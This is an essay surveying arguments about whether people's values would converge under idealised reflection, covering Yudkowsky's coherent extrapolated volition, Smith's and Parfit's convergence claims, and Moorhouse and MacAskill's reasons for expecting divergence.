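The main reason for expecting agreement is that people have similar minds. Yudkowsky says human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that we take our shared emotions so much for granted that we hardly notice them when we argue about morality. He also thinks many disagreements would disappear because they come from factual mistakes, bad reasoning, impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or decisions that we wouldn't want the AI to count.

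He adds that kind wishes reinforce one another, while hateful wishes cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. Suppose two peoples each have a hundred members who wish their own side well and the other side harm, and ten other people wish both sides well. If each good wish counts as +1 and each bad wish as −1, the wishes of the two hundred hostile people add up to zero for each side, so the other ten people decide the result.

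This depends on the two sides being equally large. If one people has 150 members and the other has 50, the larger gets a total of 110 and the smaller gets −90. The kind people's wishes still add up, but hatred of the smaller people no longer cancels out. Yudkowsky could answer that the smaller people would strongly object to being harmed, and that blocking harm takes less agreement than causing it. He also expects people to lose some of their hatred as they become who they wish to be, and both answers protect the smaller people more than the arithmetic does.

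People with similar minds may still not converge if reflection takes them far from ordinary life. Armstrong points out in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that people resemble each other much more in everyday decisions than in large-scale ones. If we know that somebody is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist or an extreme libertarian, we can tell a lot about how she would reorganise the world, but not whether she is rude or compassionate. Extrapolation could therefore increase disagreement if it leads people to apply their principles more consistently and to larger questions.

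Soares is more optimistic, and guesses that running CEV on him alone would give much the same result as running it on all of humanity, perhaps because his extrapolated preferences would include running it on humanity. He cares about fairness and about letting humanity choose its own future, so he has a reason to let everyone decide. That would be agreement on a procedure, not on what is good. Someone who still wanted to rule the world after reflection would have no such reason to hand over control.

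A commenter objected that reflection would not bring all human values to a single end point. A defender of Soares expected people to agree about whether slavery is wrong, but not about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The defender also thought that Catholics and utilitarians might end up agreeing, on the grounds that Catholicism is false and people would have to avoid some simple truths to keep believing it. Where they still disagreed, the defender argued, the universe is large enough for people to live in different ways.

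Slavery and ice cream are easy cases, though, because most people today already reject slavery and hardly anyone thinks other people's ice cream is a moral issue. Tomasik's example of abortion is harder. He says some non-religious people have thought about it long and hard and still believe it is wrong, while others have thought just as hard and disagree. This doesn't prove that their extrapolated views would differ, since neither group has had anything like the time or knowledge an idealising procedure would provide. But letting everyone live as they like won't satisfy someone who thinks abortion is killing.

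The objector explained in a comment that they disagreed less about whether Catholics and utilitarians would converge than about whether there is one correct way to extrapolate anyone's preferences. The objector borrowed an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which several train lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. Different moral principles likewise recommend mostly the same things in familiar circumstances, so if someone has only faced those circumstances, there may be no fact about which principle she was following. The defender replied that the number of arbitrary choices we would have to make is an open empirical question, and guessed that there would be few for high-stakes moral questions. Neither offered much evidence about what extrapolation would do.

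Commenters also disagreed about Soares's view that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their morals forever. One answered that it wouldn't have seemed tragic to a Roman. Another compared holding the Romans to their values to holding a five-year-old to a choice of career, which the child would later regret. But as a third pointed out, the fact that later societies have different values doesn't show that a Roman would have come to share them by reflecting. A conquered country, for example, can acquire its conqueror's values without any of its people having found a good reason to change their minds.

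Another commenter predicted that his own extrapolated preferences, his wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would be very different. Someone replied that this depends on what the AI extrapolates. The four people are the same if it starts from how human minds work in general, but probably not if it starts from everything in each particular mind.

The reply treats the first option as closer to the spirit of CEV, but Yudkowsky's paper describes a detailed model of each individual mind. He expects many personal details to be left out of the result because they are unpredictable or other people don't share them. He mentions extrapolating an "idealized generic human" only as a fallback if CEV fails. Four people would agree if the AI ignored all their differences, but that wouldn't tell us whether Biden and Putin would agree.

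### Moods, and the order of arguments

Even one person's reflection is path-dependent, as with Fred the hunter-gatherer. Whether someone trusts an argument can depend on her mood when she hears it and on the arguments she heard before. If she first hears about the suffering of animals on a day when she is grieving, she might build the rest of her morality around preventing pain, but she might not if she first hears about it on a better day, after reading a defence of the traditional farming life. Years of careful reflection could then take her further along whichever path she had started on.

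Tomasik thinks people's moral intuitions come from countless small accidents of evolution and upbringing. Extrapolating the same people's views could produce drastically different results, depending on which intuitions the process happened to make more prominent. He also sees no neutral way to choose whose minds to include, since one could include animals, dead people or people who were never born.

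Yudkowsky accepts that something as small as a bird singing outside the programmers' window might change what eventually happens to humanity. If several different outcomes are each best by their own standards, he doesn't mind which one people get, provided that it is good to live in. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an unpredictable procedure would end in disaster, because an outcome can be unpredictable and still good. But accepting any of these outcomes means giving up the idea that people would all want one particular thing on reflection.

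His other reply is that the AI doesn't need to predict individuals. It might be 99% confident that between 78 and 82% of people would agree with some claim, without knowing which side any particular person would take. That is plausible if the accidents affect people independently, as they do when the AI extrapolates the thousand villagers separately. It is less plausible when people influence one another, because an accident that changes one villager's mind can then change everyone else's. So growing up together may make people agree more while making it harder to predict what they will agree on.

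If the AI finds a lot of spread, it is supposed to leave the question open. So the butterfly-effect objection suggests that CEV might act on very little beyond what people already agree on, but it does not show that CEV would act on an arbitrary moral view.

### What if little coheres?

Yudkowsky says we might discover that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. An AI in that position must not make up an answer. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely.

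He would allow a few more attempts before giving up. The AI could extrapolate people further, or carry out the steps in a different order, and stop if it found enough agreement. He thinks three tries might be reasonable, but that programmers who needed sixteen should rethink the whole approach. With more tries, they would be more likely to pick the procedure whose results they happened to like. Looking only for agreement could also mislead them. If people agreed after ten years of reflection but split again after fifty, an AI that stopped at ten would find agreement because of when it stopped.

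According to Arbital, if people's extrapolated wishes conflict only in some places, the AI should act where they agree and ignore the rest. Conflict everywhere would suggest that the programmers had chosen a silly definition of what people want, because it is hard to believe that there is no sense in which people would want to avoid being turned into paperclips.

But the article also describes a weaker kind of help for people who disagree. If two people ask for juice and you can carry only one kind, you should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you could find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets the better deal. This seems sensible for juice, but it goes beyond acting only where people agree. It needs a rule for combining conflicting preferences, and people could disagree about whether a coin toss is a fair way to choose between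 two visions of the future.

Leaving things alone is a good response to many disagreements, especially when people can go their separate ways and decide later, but it is less acceptable to people who think something terrible is already happening. If half of humanity concluded on reflection that farming animals was an atrocity, and the other half strongly wanted it to continue, inaction would give the second half what it wanted, even though neither half had enough agreement.

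Shutting the AI down isn't neutral either. Yudkowsky says the programmers can refuse to go ahead at any point before the final decision, leaving humanity no worse off than before. But he also expects that somebody careless will eventually build an AI that kills everyone. If he is right about that, a safe shutdown gives people time to try something else but doesn't remove the danger that CEV was meant to deal with.

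Most people's extrapolated wishes could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people are selfish even after reflection. They might support a rule that anyone with a computer can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't hurt any of the voters, so only the 20% who cared about fairness would object. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to build in a guarantee against it, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone which moral views were acceptable. Arbital suggests a second attempt that leaves out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had the power.

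Yudkowsky's own safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and he expects that something about even a very good future would horrify us. A judge who said no might therefore be preventing a disaster, or might be rejecting a good future because part of it was horrifying.

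## Smith and Parfit: the argument that informed, rational people would agree

Yudkowsky expected people's wishes to overlap because human minds are alike. The moral philosophers Michael Smith and Derek Parfit expected agreement because they thought good reasoning would lead people to it. Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about what fully rational people would want, while Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) is about what people would believe if they thought in ideal conditions. Smith has since replaced his original defence of convergence with another.

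### If there are reasons, rational people agree

Smith's original argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
2. Claims about reasons are not relative to the speaker. If one person says there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances and another denies it, at most one of them is right.
3. So if there are any reasons for action, all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

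The first premise explains how people can be wrong about their reasons. Fred had no reason to ask for the wrong box, because he wouldn't have wanted it if he had known where the diamond was.

A person's fully rational self is her adviser, and she shouldn't always do what it would do itself. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines a man who cares only about his own long-term pleasure and would get more of it from an apple than from a chocolate. His fully rational self would simply eat the apple. But suppose he can resist the chocolate only by hurting himself. If that would hurt enough, his fully rational self would advise him to eat the chocolate.

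Smith took most of his account of full rationality from the philosopher Bernard Williams. As Sobel describes it in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes imagining her options vividly. Smith added that she must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care whether her desires are coherent and justified as a whole.

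The second premise is about what people mean when they say there is a reason to do something. Suppose one sister says there is a reason to keep a promise they made to their dying father, and the other says there isn't. They seem to contradict each other, and Smith thinks they really do. If "reason" meant "reason from my point of view", each would be talking about herself and both could be right. Smith therefore concludes that whether there is a reason can't depend on whose fully rational self we consult.

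The conclusion is that there are reasons for action only if fully rational people would agree, which leaves open whether they would. Smith says some philosophers have accepted his account of what morality requires and concluded that nothing meets the requirement.

The convergence also has to include every possible rational being. Smith imagines that everyone alive wants only one thing, as much pleasure in the world as possible. They would all agree, but only because they share that desire, and a population with different desires could agree on something else. Smith thinks morality can't depend on what people happen to want.

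### What they would have to agree on

Smith thinks rational people with different tastes can still agree about what to do in each case, because he treats a person's preferences as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would be worth visiting.

Sobel argues that this only works for some preferences, using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. A dislike of spinach is a taste, because someone who dislikes it is usually happy to eat it if she comes to like it. Opposition to cruelty is an ideal if she doesn't want to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. Smith's fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ideals that nobody thinks are compulsory, such as always dressing well even when one doesn't feel like it.

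Agreement in Smith's sense also doesn't mean that people want the same outcome. If two people each want the last slice of cake for themselves, their desires are the same in his sense, because they have the same content from each person's own point of view. Ana and her colleague could likewise agree that everyone should favour their own brother, and then help different men. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, finds an apparent tension between the idea that ideal desires are the same for everyone and the idea that a parent has special reasons to care for her own child. Even if Smith can resolve this tension, fully rational people might still want outcomes that conflict.

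### How much coherence can do

People may still want different things after learning more facts, so Smith needed another part of full rationality to make their desires converge. In *The Moral Problem*, he relies heavily on coherence. Suppose a woman wants to help her sick neighbour, a colleague who has lost his job, and an injured dog. A general desire to relieve suffering would make sense of all three desires and give her a reason to help strangers she has never thought about. If she also wants to see a rival humiliated, that desire will fit badly with the rest, and she may lose it. Making desires more coherent can therefore add new ones and remove old ones, and people who start out wanting different things might end up wanting the same things.

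Hills (2008) denies in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that rational deliberation has to include making desires systematically justifiable. A man who loves his wife, cricket and old maps isn't obviously making a mistake if he has no principle that connects them.

Even if coherence is required, people can achieve it in different ways, as could the man whose beliefs about killing and war conflicted. Smith accepts that people can want very different things without seeming incoherent. So he also relies on the claim that people's beliefs about what is desirable would converge as they argued, and that their desires would follow their beliefs.

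Smith now thinks this step failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his own views coherent, carefully considers the other's premises, and rejects them on what he takes to be good grounds. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

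At least one of them may have started from bad premises, but Smith can't say which without already knowing what is desirable, which convergence was meant to establish. In 1994 he had blamed bad premises on group-think and intellectual arrogance. He admits he never showed how to tell who had these faults without assuming the answer.

### The record of past agreement

Smith also argued from history. He claimed that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are hard to see. He pointed out that people who argue about morality already share many words that both describe and evaluate, like "cruel" and "brave", and that argument had helped end earlier disagreements that seemed as stubborn as today's. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis, and explains that it is meant to keep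 present disagreement from troubling moral realists.

Sobel replies that much past agreement had other causes. People got the facts or the logic wrong, those who might have objected were in no position to do so, both sides had similar upbringings, or the winner was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. To support his claim, Smith would need historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Sobel finds no such cases in Smith's book.

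He also uses one of Smith's own points against him. Smith endorsed a remark from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics is very young, so we can't yet predict whether people will agree about it as they do about mathematics. But if religious belief held moral reasoning back, then past agreement that rested on religious authority is poor evidence of what people would conclude by reasoning freely. This leaves little historical evidence either way about whether people will go on disagreeing.

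Sobel also rejects the second premise. The sisters could genuinely disagree about what Ana has reason to do, even if Ana's reasons depend on her own desires, because there is a fact about what she would want if she deliberated well. This view can't easily provide a reason that applies to everyone, whatever they want, and Smith might answer that moral claims are about such reasons. But his premise is hard to accept, because it implies that if fully rational people failed to converge, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting.

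Smith now takes much the same view of ice cream. He says he was wrong to require people to converge on non-moral reasons, and that these can depend on whatever a person happens to want. He still thinks moral reasons have to apply to everyone.

### What any ideal agent would want

Smith's newer argument starts from what it is to be an agent. For some kinds of thing, what the thing is sets the standard for being a good one. A parasite lives off its host, so a tapeworm that feeds itself well at its host's expense is a good parasite, even if we dislike tapeworms. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants. By this standard, an ideal agent would be as good as possible at knowing the world and satisfying its desires, and its success wouldn't depend on luck.

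A thirty-year-old woman who wants to sail round the world at fifty could ruin the plan by gambling away her savings or neglecting her health. If she avoids this only because she happens not to feel like gambling, her later success is partly luck. Smith thinks her success would be more secure if, simply because she was an ideal agent, she wanted to preserve her future abilities and not to interfere with her future use of them.

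She also depends on other people, who had to look after her as a baby and could still deceive her or lock her up. So she is secure only among people who want her to have the abilities of an agent and don't want to interfere with her. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that each wants everyone to have these abilities and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them, unless that use would itself be interference. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) summarises the resulting reasons as reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever one likes.

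If the argument works, it shows that all possible ideal agents would converge, but on much less than a complete moral view. Smith admits that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague in both scope and weight. Extreme agony plainly interferes with someone's agency and the faintest pain doesn't, but there is no exact point between them at which interference begins. He thinks further reflection might make the reasons more precise. If it doesn't, people will have to agree on social rules.

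The argument also covers animals, because Smith includes every being that can know the world and act on its desires, whether or not it can think about morality. Keeping a hen where she can't stretch her wings would presumably count as interference, but the argument doesn't settle how Californians should weigh that against the price of eggs.

The weakest step in the argument goes from what an agent needs from others to what she must want for them. A tyrant would be safer if everyone else wanted to help him, but it doesn't follow that he must want to help them. Smith points out that a tyrant's power is fragile, since someone else would be stronger in slightly different circumstances. But in those circumstances, other people's goodwill would protect the tyrant, not his own. Smith answers that the same standard applies to all agents, so if it requires goodwill from everyone else, it requires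 goodwill from the tyrant too.

That answer will convince only people who accept Smith's standard, which requires an ideal agent's success to be secure even against other agents. Humeans, who follow David Hume in thinking that no basic desire is rational or irrational in itself, can prefer a less demanding standard. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith says the Humean view contradicts itself, because it allows an ideal agent to have any desires at all but also requires her to have particular ones. But a Humean can avoid the contradiction by requiring less security. In the 2024 paper, Smith grants that he has shown only that his conception is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best available.

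### Parfit's Convergence Claim

Parfit rejected Smith's starting point. In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), he argues that our reasons come from facts about what is worth doing, not from our desires or aims. On this view, somebody's agony gives others a reason to help, whether or not any version of them would want to.

His Convergence Claim, in *On What Matters*, is therefore about beliefs. It concerns normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what people ought to do or have reason to do. Parfit claims that we would have similar normative beliefs if everyone

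- knew all the relevant non-normative facts,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
- was free from distorting influences.

Informed, rational people could agree about reasons and still make different choices. In one of Parfit's examples, rescuers can save either your leg or the life of a stranger called Black. He thinks you could rationally choose either, because you have strong reasons to care about your leg but could also regard Black's well-being as mattering as much as yours. Two people could therefore agree on every reason, yet one would keep her leg while the other saved Black. Parfit also thinks there are often no precise truths about how strong different reasons are. So even if his claim about agreement is entirely right, people's all-things-considered preferences would still differ somewhat.

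Parfit thought a lot depended on the claim that informed, rational people would agree. He thought we can't see or measure normative truths but recognise them by thinking, roughly as we do in mathematics. If people still disagreed deeply after thinking in ideal conditions, none of them could be confident that their own intuitions were the reliable ones. We would also have reason to doubt that there was any truth to recognise. Disagreement is less of a problem for a realist who thinks moral truths might be hidden from us, but that realist would have to explain how we could know any of them.

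Parfit argued that people disagree now because they are not yet in ideal conditions. Many disagree because they have different beliefs about God or other non-normative matters, or because an answer would suit their own interests. Some use "wrong" in different senses and talk past each other. Others wrongly assume that a question has a precise answer, so both sides defend an answer that is too exact. He also thought the main moral theories were closer than they looked. He argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism (which judges rules by their results) support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

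Some of these explanations are plausible in particular cases, but it is hard to decide what counts as a distorting influence. We know that self-interest distorts judgement, because it also makes people misjudge things we can check, such as how well they drive. Upbringing is harder to classify, since it gives people the moral beliefs Parfit would want them to keep as well as those he would want them to lose. If we called an influence distorting merely because it led people to disagree with us, the Convergence Claim would be true by definition. Professional philosophers, who come closer than most people to meeting some of the conditions, still disagree.

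### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Sharon Street discusses him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), along with other characters who have strange but perfectly coherent values. This Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and he hurts his victims because he knows exactly what they feel. Making his desires more coherent would not change his aim, because having only one aim already makes him more coherent than most people.

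Caligula is a serious problem for Smith's original argument. If he counts as fully rational, then fully rational beings don't converge, and on Smith's account nobody has any reason to do anything. If he doesn't, Smith has to say what is wrong with Caligula's reasoning. He can't just say that Caligula disagrees with everyone else, because that assumes the convergence he was trying to prove.

On Smith's newer argument, Caligula isn't an ideal agent because he doesn't want to help others or leave them alone. Caligula might not care. A tapeworm that stopped feeding off its host would be a worse parasite, but we wouldn't say it had done anything it had reason not to do. Smith would reply that reasons have to get their authority from somewhere, and that the standards of agency apply to anyone who acts, including Caligula. David Enoch raised this kind of objection in a 2006 paper, *Agency, Shmagency*.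 He asked why someone should care about being an agent when he could be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but doesn't have the unwanted aims. Neither side has persuaded the other.

Parfit would say that Caligula is wrong about his reasons, because other people's agony gives him a decisive reason not to cause it, even if he wants to cause it. But this doesn't support the Convergence Claim, because the ideal conditions don't include recognising that reason, and the claim would be trivial if they did.

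The claim's limited scope is a better defense against counterexamples. The claim is about normative beliefs, so it allows for a Caligula who believes that suffering is bad but doesn't care. It is also about humans rather than every possible mind, so one unusual emperor who sincerely believed he ought to torture people would hardly count against it. It would be false if ideal reflection led a large part of humanity to share that emperor's belief.

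Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to make people suffer, given what he values. She thinks this sounds outrageous mainly because we picture an ordinary human, who would have friends, doubts and other desires that conflicted with his cruelty. Someone whose only aim was to make people suffer would be more like an alien, and the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

Gibbard agrees that Caligula is coherent but can still say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone. He thinks that when we judge what someone ought to do, we are planning what to do in that person's position. Someone who treats opposition to cruelty as an ideal, and not as a taste, will plan not to be cruel even if she turns out to be Caligula.

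People can accept that Caligula is coherent without approving of him. But his example makes it hard to believe that facts and consistency alone would bring every possible mind to the same view. Whether they would bring human beings to the same view is a separate question, and an imaginary case is not much evidence about it.

### Why idealise at all?

Both arguments assume that what people would want or believe after some improvement matters more than what they want or believe now. A realist like Parfit can easily justify this, because people who think better are more likely to find the truth. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch argues that subjectivists have no such justification.

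He compares idealising a person to repairing a watch. We change the battery because there is a fact about what time it is, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the correct time, there would be no point in changing the battery. Subjectivists think that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, so it is unclear why they would want to correct those attitudes first.

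Enoch thinks subjectivists idealise desires because people's actual desires give obviously wrong answers, such as that Fred would be better off with the wrong box. That would make idealisation a fix added to get the results that a non-subjectivist would expect. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Parfit explicitly agreed with Enoch. Enoch allows that subjectivists can avoid this objection if they admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it.

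Sobel replies that subjectivists have a good reason of their own to idealise, at least in a theory of what is good for a person. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without realising how badly they would get on, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. With accurate information, her desires would be about the actual options, and we can give her that information without first deciding which option is good.

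He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them. These precautions improve the test even though there is no right answer apart from what she likes.

This is a convincing answer to Enoch about information, but it justifies only a modest idealisation, one that gives a person a clearer view of her options. A fully informed Caligula would know exactly what he was choosing, but he might still choose it. The answer doesn't explain why a person's desires should also form a unified system, as Smith wanted, or why Fred should lose his hatred of Steve. Arguments for convergence rely heavily on those further improvements, which need a separate defence.

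Even complete information may be impossible. Sobel points out that nobody could learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because only one could be her first.

### Which ideal self?

There are many ways to idealise a person beyond correcting plain mistakes. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that subjectivists have no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose a certain novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist will think the novel opened her eyes if her idealising procedure includes it, and that she escaped brainwashing if it doesn't. Either procedure would leave her content with the result, and subjectivists have no further truth to check the procedures against.

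The most natural choice is to give people all the information there is. Carlsmith imagines the result as "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have turned into an alien with Carlsmith's memories. And if people can't work out what to want from facts alone, galaxy Joe can't settle his own conflicts just by knowing all the facts.

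Another option is to use whichever procedure the person herself endorses. But people can be torn about procedures too, and someone may endorse a bad one, such as a procedure that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned much. We might then ask which procedure she would endorse after being idealised, but that is circular, like asking what she would think if she were wiser. Her approval afterwards isn't enough either, because someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could easily make her grateful for it.

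This makes claims of convergence harder to test. Two people might reach different views because their basic values differ or only because they went through different procedures, and they might reach the same view because the procedure led them to it. Convergence would be much more impressive if it held across many procedures that reasonable people would accept, and Carlsmith thinks there may be some agreement of this kind. For example, few of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, though agreement on that is far from a shared moral view.

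Carlsmith doesn't think convergence would settle the matter for him anyway. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he would still have to decide what to do about it.

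## MacAskill and Moorhouse: the argument that reflection would not bring agreement

Smith and Parfit tried to show that people who reasoned well would agree. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that such people probably wouldn't, or at least not closely enough.

The convergence they have in mind is demanding. It must be widespread, including most of the people who hold power; accurate, meaning that those people correctly understand what makes the future good; and motivating, meaning that they want the good *de dicto* and make a serious effort to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this would happen in reasonably good conditions, where nothing like extinction or an irreversible early decision has already ruined the chance.

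If reflection would lead everyone to the same moral view, it might hardly matter who was in charge. Even a dictator would work out what was best, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that a surprising number of people he talks to believe something like this, including some who are quite sceptical of moral realism.

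How closely people would have to agree depends on a premise from an earlier essay in the same series, *No Easy Eutopia*. It claims that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, two people who agree about nearly everything could each think the other's ideal future would waste most of its potential.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but they may want these things for different purposes.

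People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. Someone with very unusual moral views may find it hard to make friends or do business, and a group with unusual views may end up in a war. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but we can't infer from it that reflection would have led Mormons and other Americans to agree.

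But a belief that spread under pressure might still survive reflection. British pressure led many countries to abolish slavery, and hardly anyone would reconsider their opposition to slavery on learning this. The influence of conformity weakens the evidence for convergence, but it isn't evidence that people would diverge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare reflection to walking: two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but if they each walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk, in which each person's moral view keeps moving in unpredictable directions. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so people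 who reflect a hundred times as long end up about ten times as far apart.

This model assumes that nothing draws people towards any particular view, which is the point in dispute. Suppose two walkers start together, and each takes a one-metre step in a random direction every day. After 10,000 days they will be about 125 metres apart on average. Now suppose that before each step they also walk a hundredth of the way towards the same tree. After 10,000 days they will be about nine metres apart on average, and that average won't grow if they keep walking.

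After ten days, though, the average distance between them is 4.0 metres without the tree and 3.8 metres with it, so someone watching a few pairs of walkers could not tell whether there was a tree. If people have only just begun to reflect, we are in much the same position, and how little we have reflected is more a reason to be unsure whether people would converge than to think they wouldn't.

### Is moral progress a sign of convergence?

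Over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and come to accept democracy and women's equality. The World Values Survey has found that as countries industrialise and then grow richer, their people tend to become less traditional and care more about self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. If people's views improved because they became wiser and better educated, the improvement might continue until they agreed.

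Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we would probably think history had been moving in the right direction wherever it had gone, because history shaped our values. In a footnote they quote Douglas Hofstadter's story of a man watching the sun set over the sea. He sees a line of glints on the water pointing at him and thinks how lucky he is to be standing there, but his friends further along the beach each see a line pointing at them.

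The trend also has explanations unrelated to reflection. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may suit an economy that depends on educated workers, in which case they could weaken if machines did most of the work. Or countries may have become more alike to make trade easier and war less likely. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, casts doubt on the trend itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who say they haven't vetted the study, report that it found a growing gap over forty years between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia.

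Changes for the worse are also easy to overlook. Total utilitarianism favours the greatest possible sum of well-being, so it holds that an extra happy life makes the world better. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, so a total utilitarian might regard smaller families as an enormous loss. Another example is factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. Farmers now slaughter over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Many people would dispute one or both examples, but anyone who accepts them will find it hard to see history as a steady improvement.

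Even real progress may stop before people reach agreement. Slaves, workers and women helped to end their own mistreatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. The hens in Californian cages could do none of this and depended on human voters. People who will exist only if we decide to create them can't object to being left out. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that someone could design digital beings that never complain about their servitude.

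These are good reasons not to rely on the trend alone. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly concludes, in response to Smith's appeal to history, that a realist needs a genuine history of why people's moral views changed. Some changes would count for more than others. If a man defended slavery because he thought enslaved people couldn't govern themselves, and he changed his mind after learning that they could, his new view was better by his own earlier standard as well as by ours.

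### Better advice and greater wealth

People in the future may be able to reflect much more thoroughly than people today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that our best philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could reason about ethics better than any human. They think it could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each starting from a different point and lasting millions of years.

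A person who did this would learn how path-dependent her own views were. If nearly all the reflections reached the same conclusion, she would have strong evidence that something was drawing her there. If they reached many different conclusions, more computing power would not help her choose among them. Two people with excellent advisers could still start from different convictions, trust different ways of reflecting, and end up further apart. They might also decline to follow the results.

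Greater wealth might at least make people more generous. Suppose each extra dollar Tom spends on himself benefits him less than the last, while a dollar spent on others is always worth the same to him. If he starts giving money away after spending $100,000 on himself, he will give nothing from an income of $100,000, but 99% of an income of $10 million. On this argument, even someone with only a weak wish to do good would use most of their resources for it if they became rich enough.

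The rich do not behave much like Tom at present. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But in a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that giving makes up between 20 and 50% of what billionaires spend, leaving out the income they reinvest, so the 6% figure is weak evidence against the argument. A more basic problem is that selfish desires can also be hard to satisfy. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or more than his rival.

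Patience isn't an advantage only for people with good values either, because a patient fanatic would get just as rich as a patient philanthropist. People who care about the distant future will save more than people who don't, and at 5% interest their savings will grow more than a hundredfold in a century.

### If there are moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill's central argument against convergence is a dilemma. They think that if moral realism is true, people probably wouldn't be motivated by what they discovered, and that if subjectivism is true, people probably wouldn't agree.

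If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for people to agree on. But if moral truths don't depend on what people want, morality may require something very different from what they would have wanted to do anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people would find the correct view strange, and perhaps alien.

Whether people would act on the moral truth depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate them. Internalists think anyone who believes an act is wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. If so, people may avoid finding out what is right, as they might avoid a lecture on how much they ought to give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. People could then all discover the truth and behave as before, like someone who agrees she ought to give more but doesn't.

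Both reactions are familiar, but that doesn't show that most people would have them after long reflection. Someone can avoid a lecture on charity because she has a good idea of what the speaker will say, but she would have to stop thinking about ethics altogether to avoid an unknown and alien truth.

It is also hard to see how people could discover a very alien moral truth. If Parfit was right that we recognise moral truths by thinking, the truth can't be too far from what would seem right to people who think carefully, and they might not find it very hard to accept. A realist who thinks the truth is further away has to explain how most people would come to believe it.

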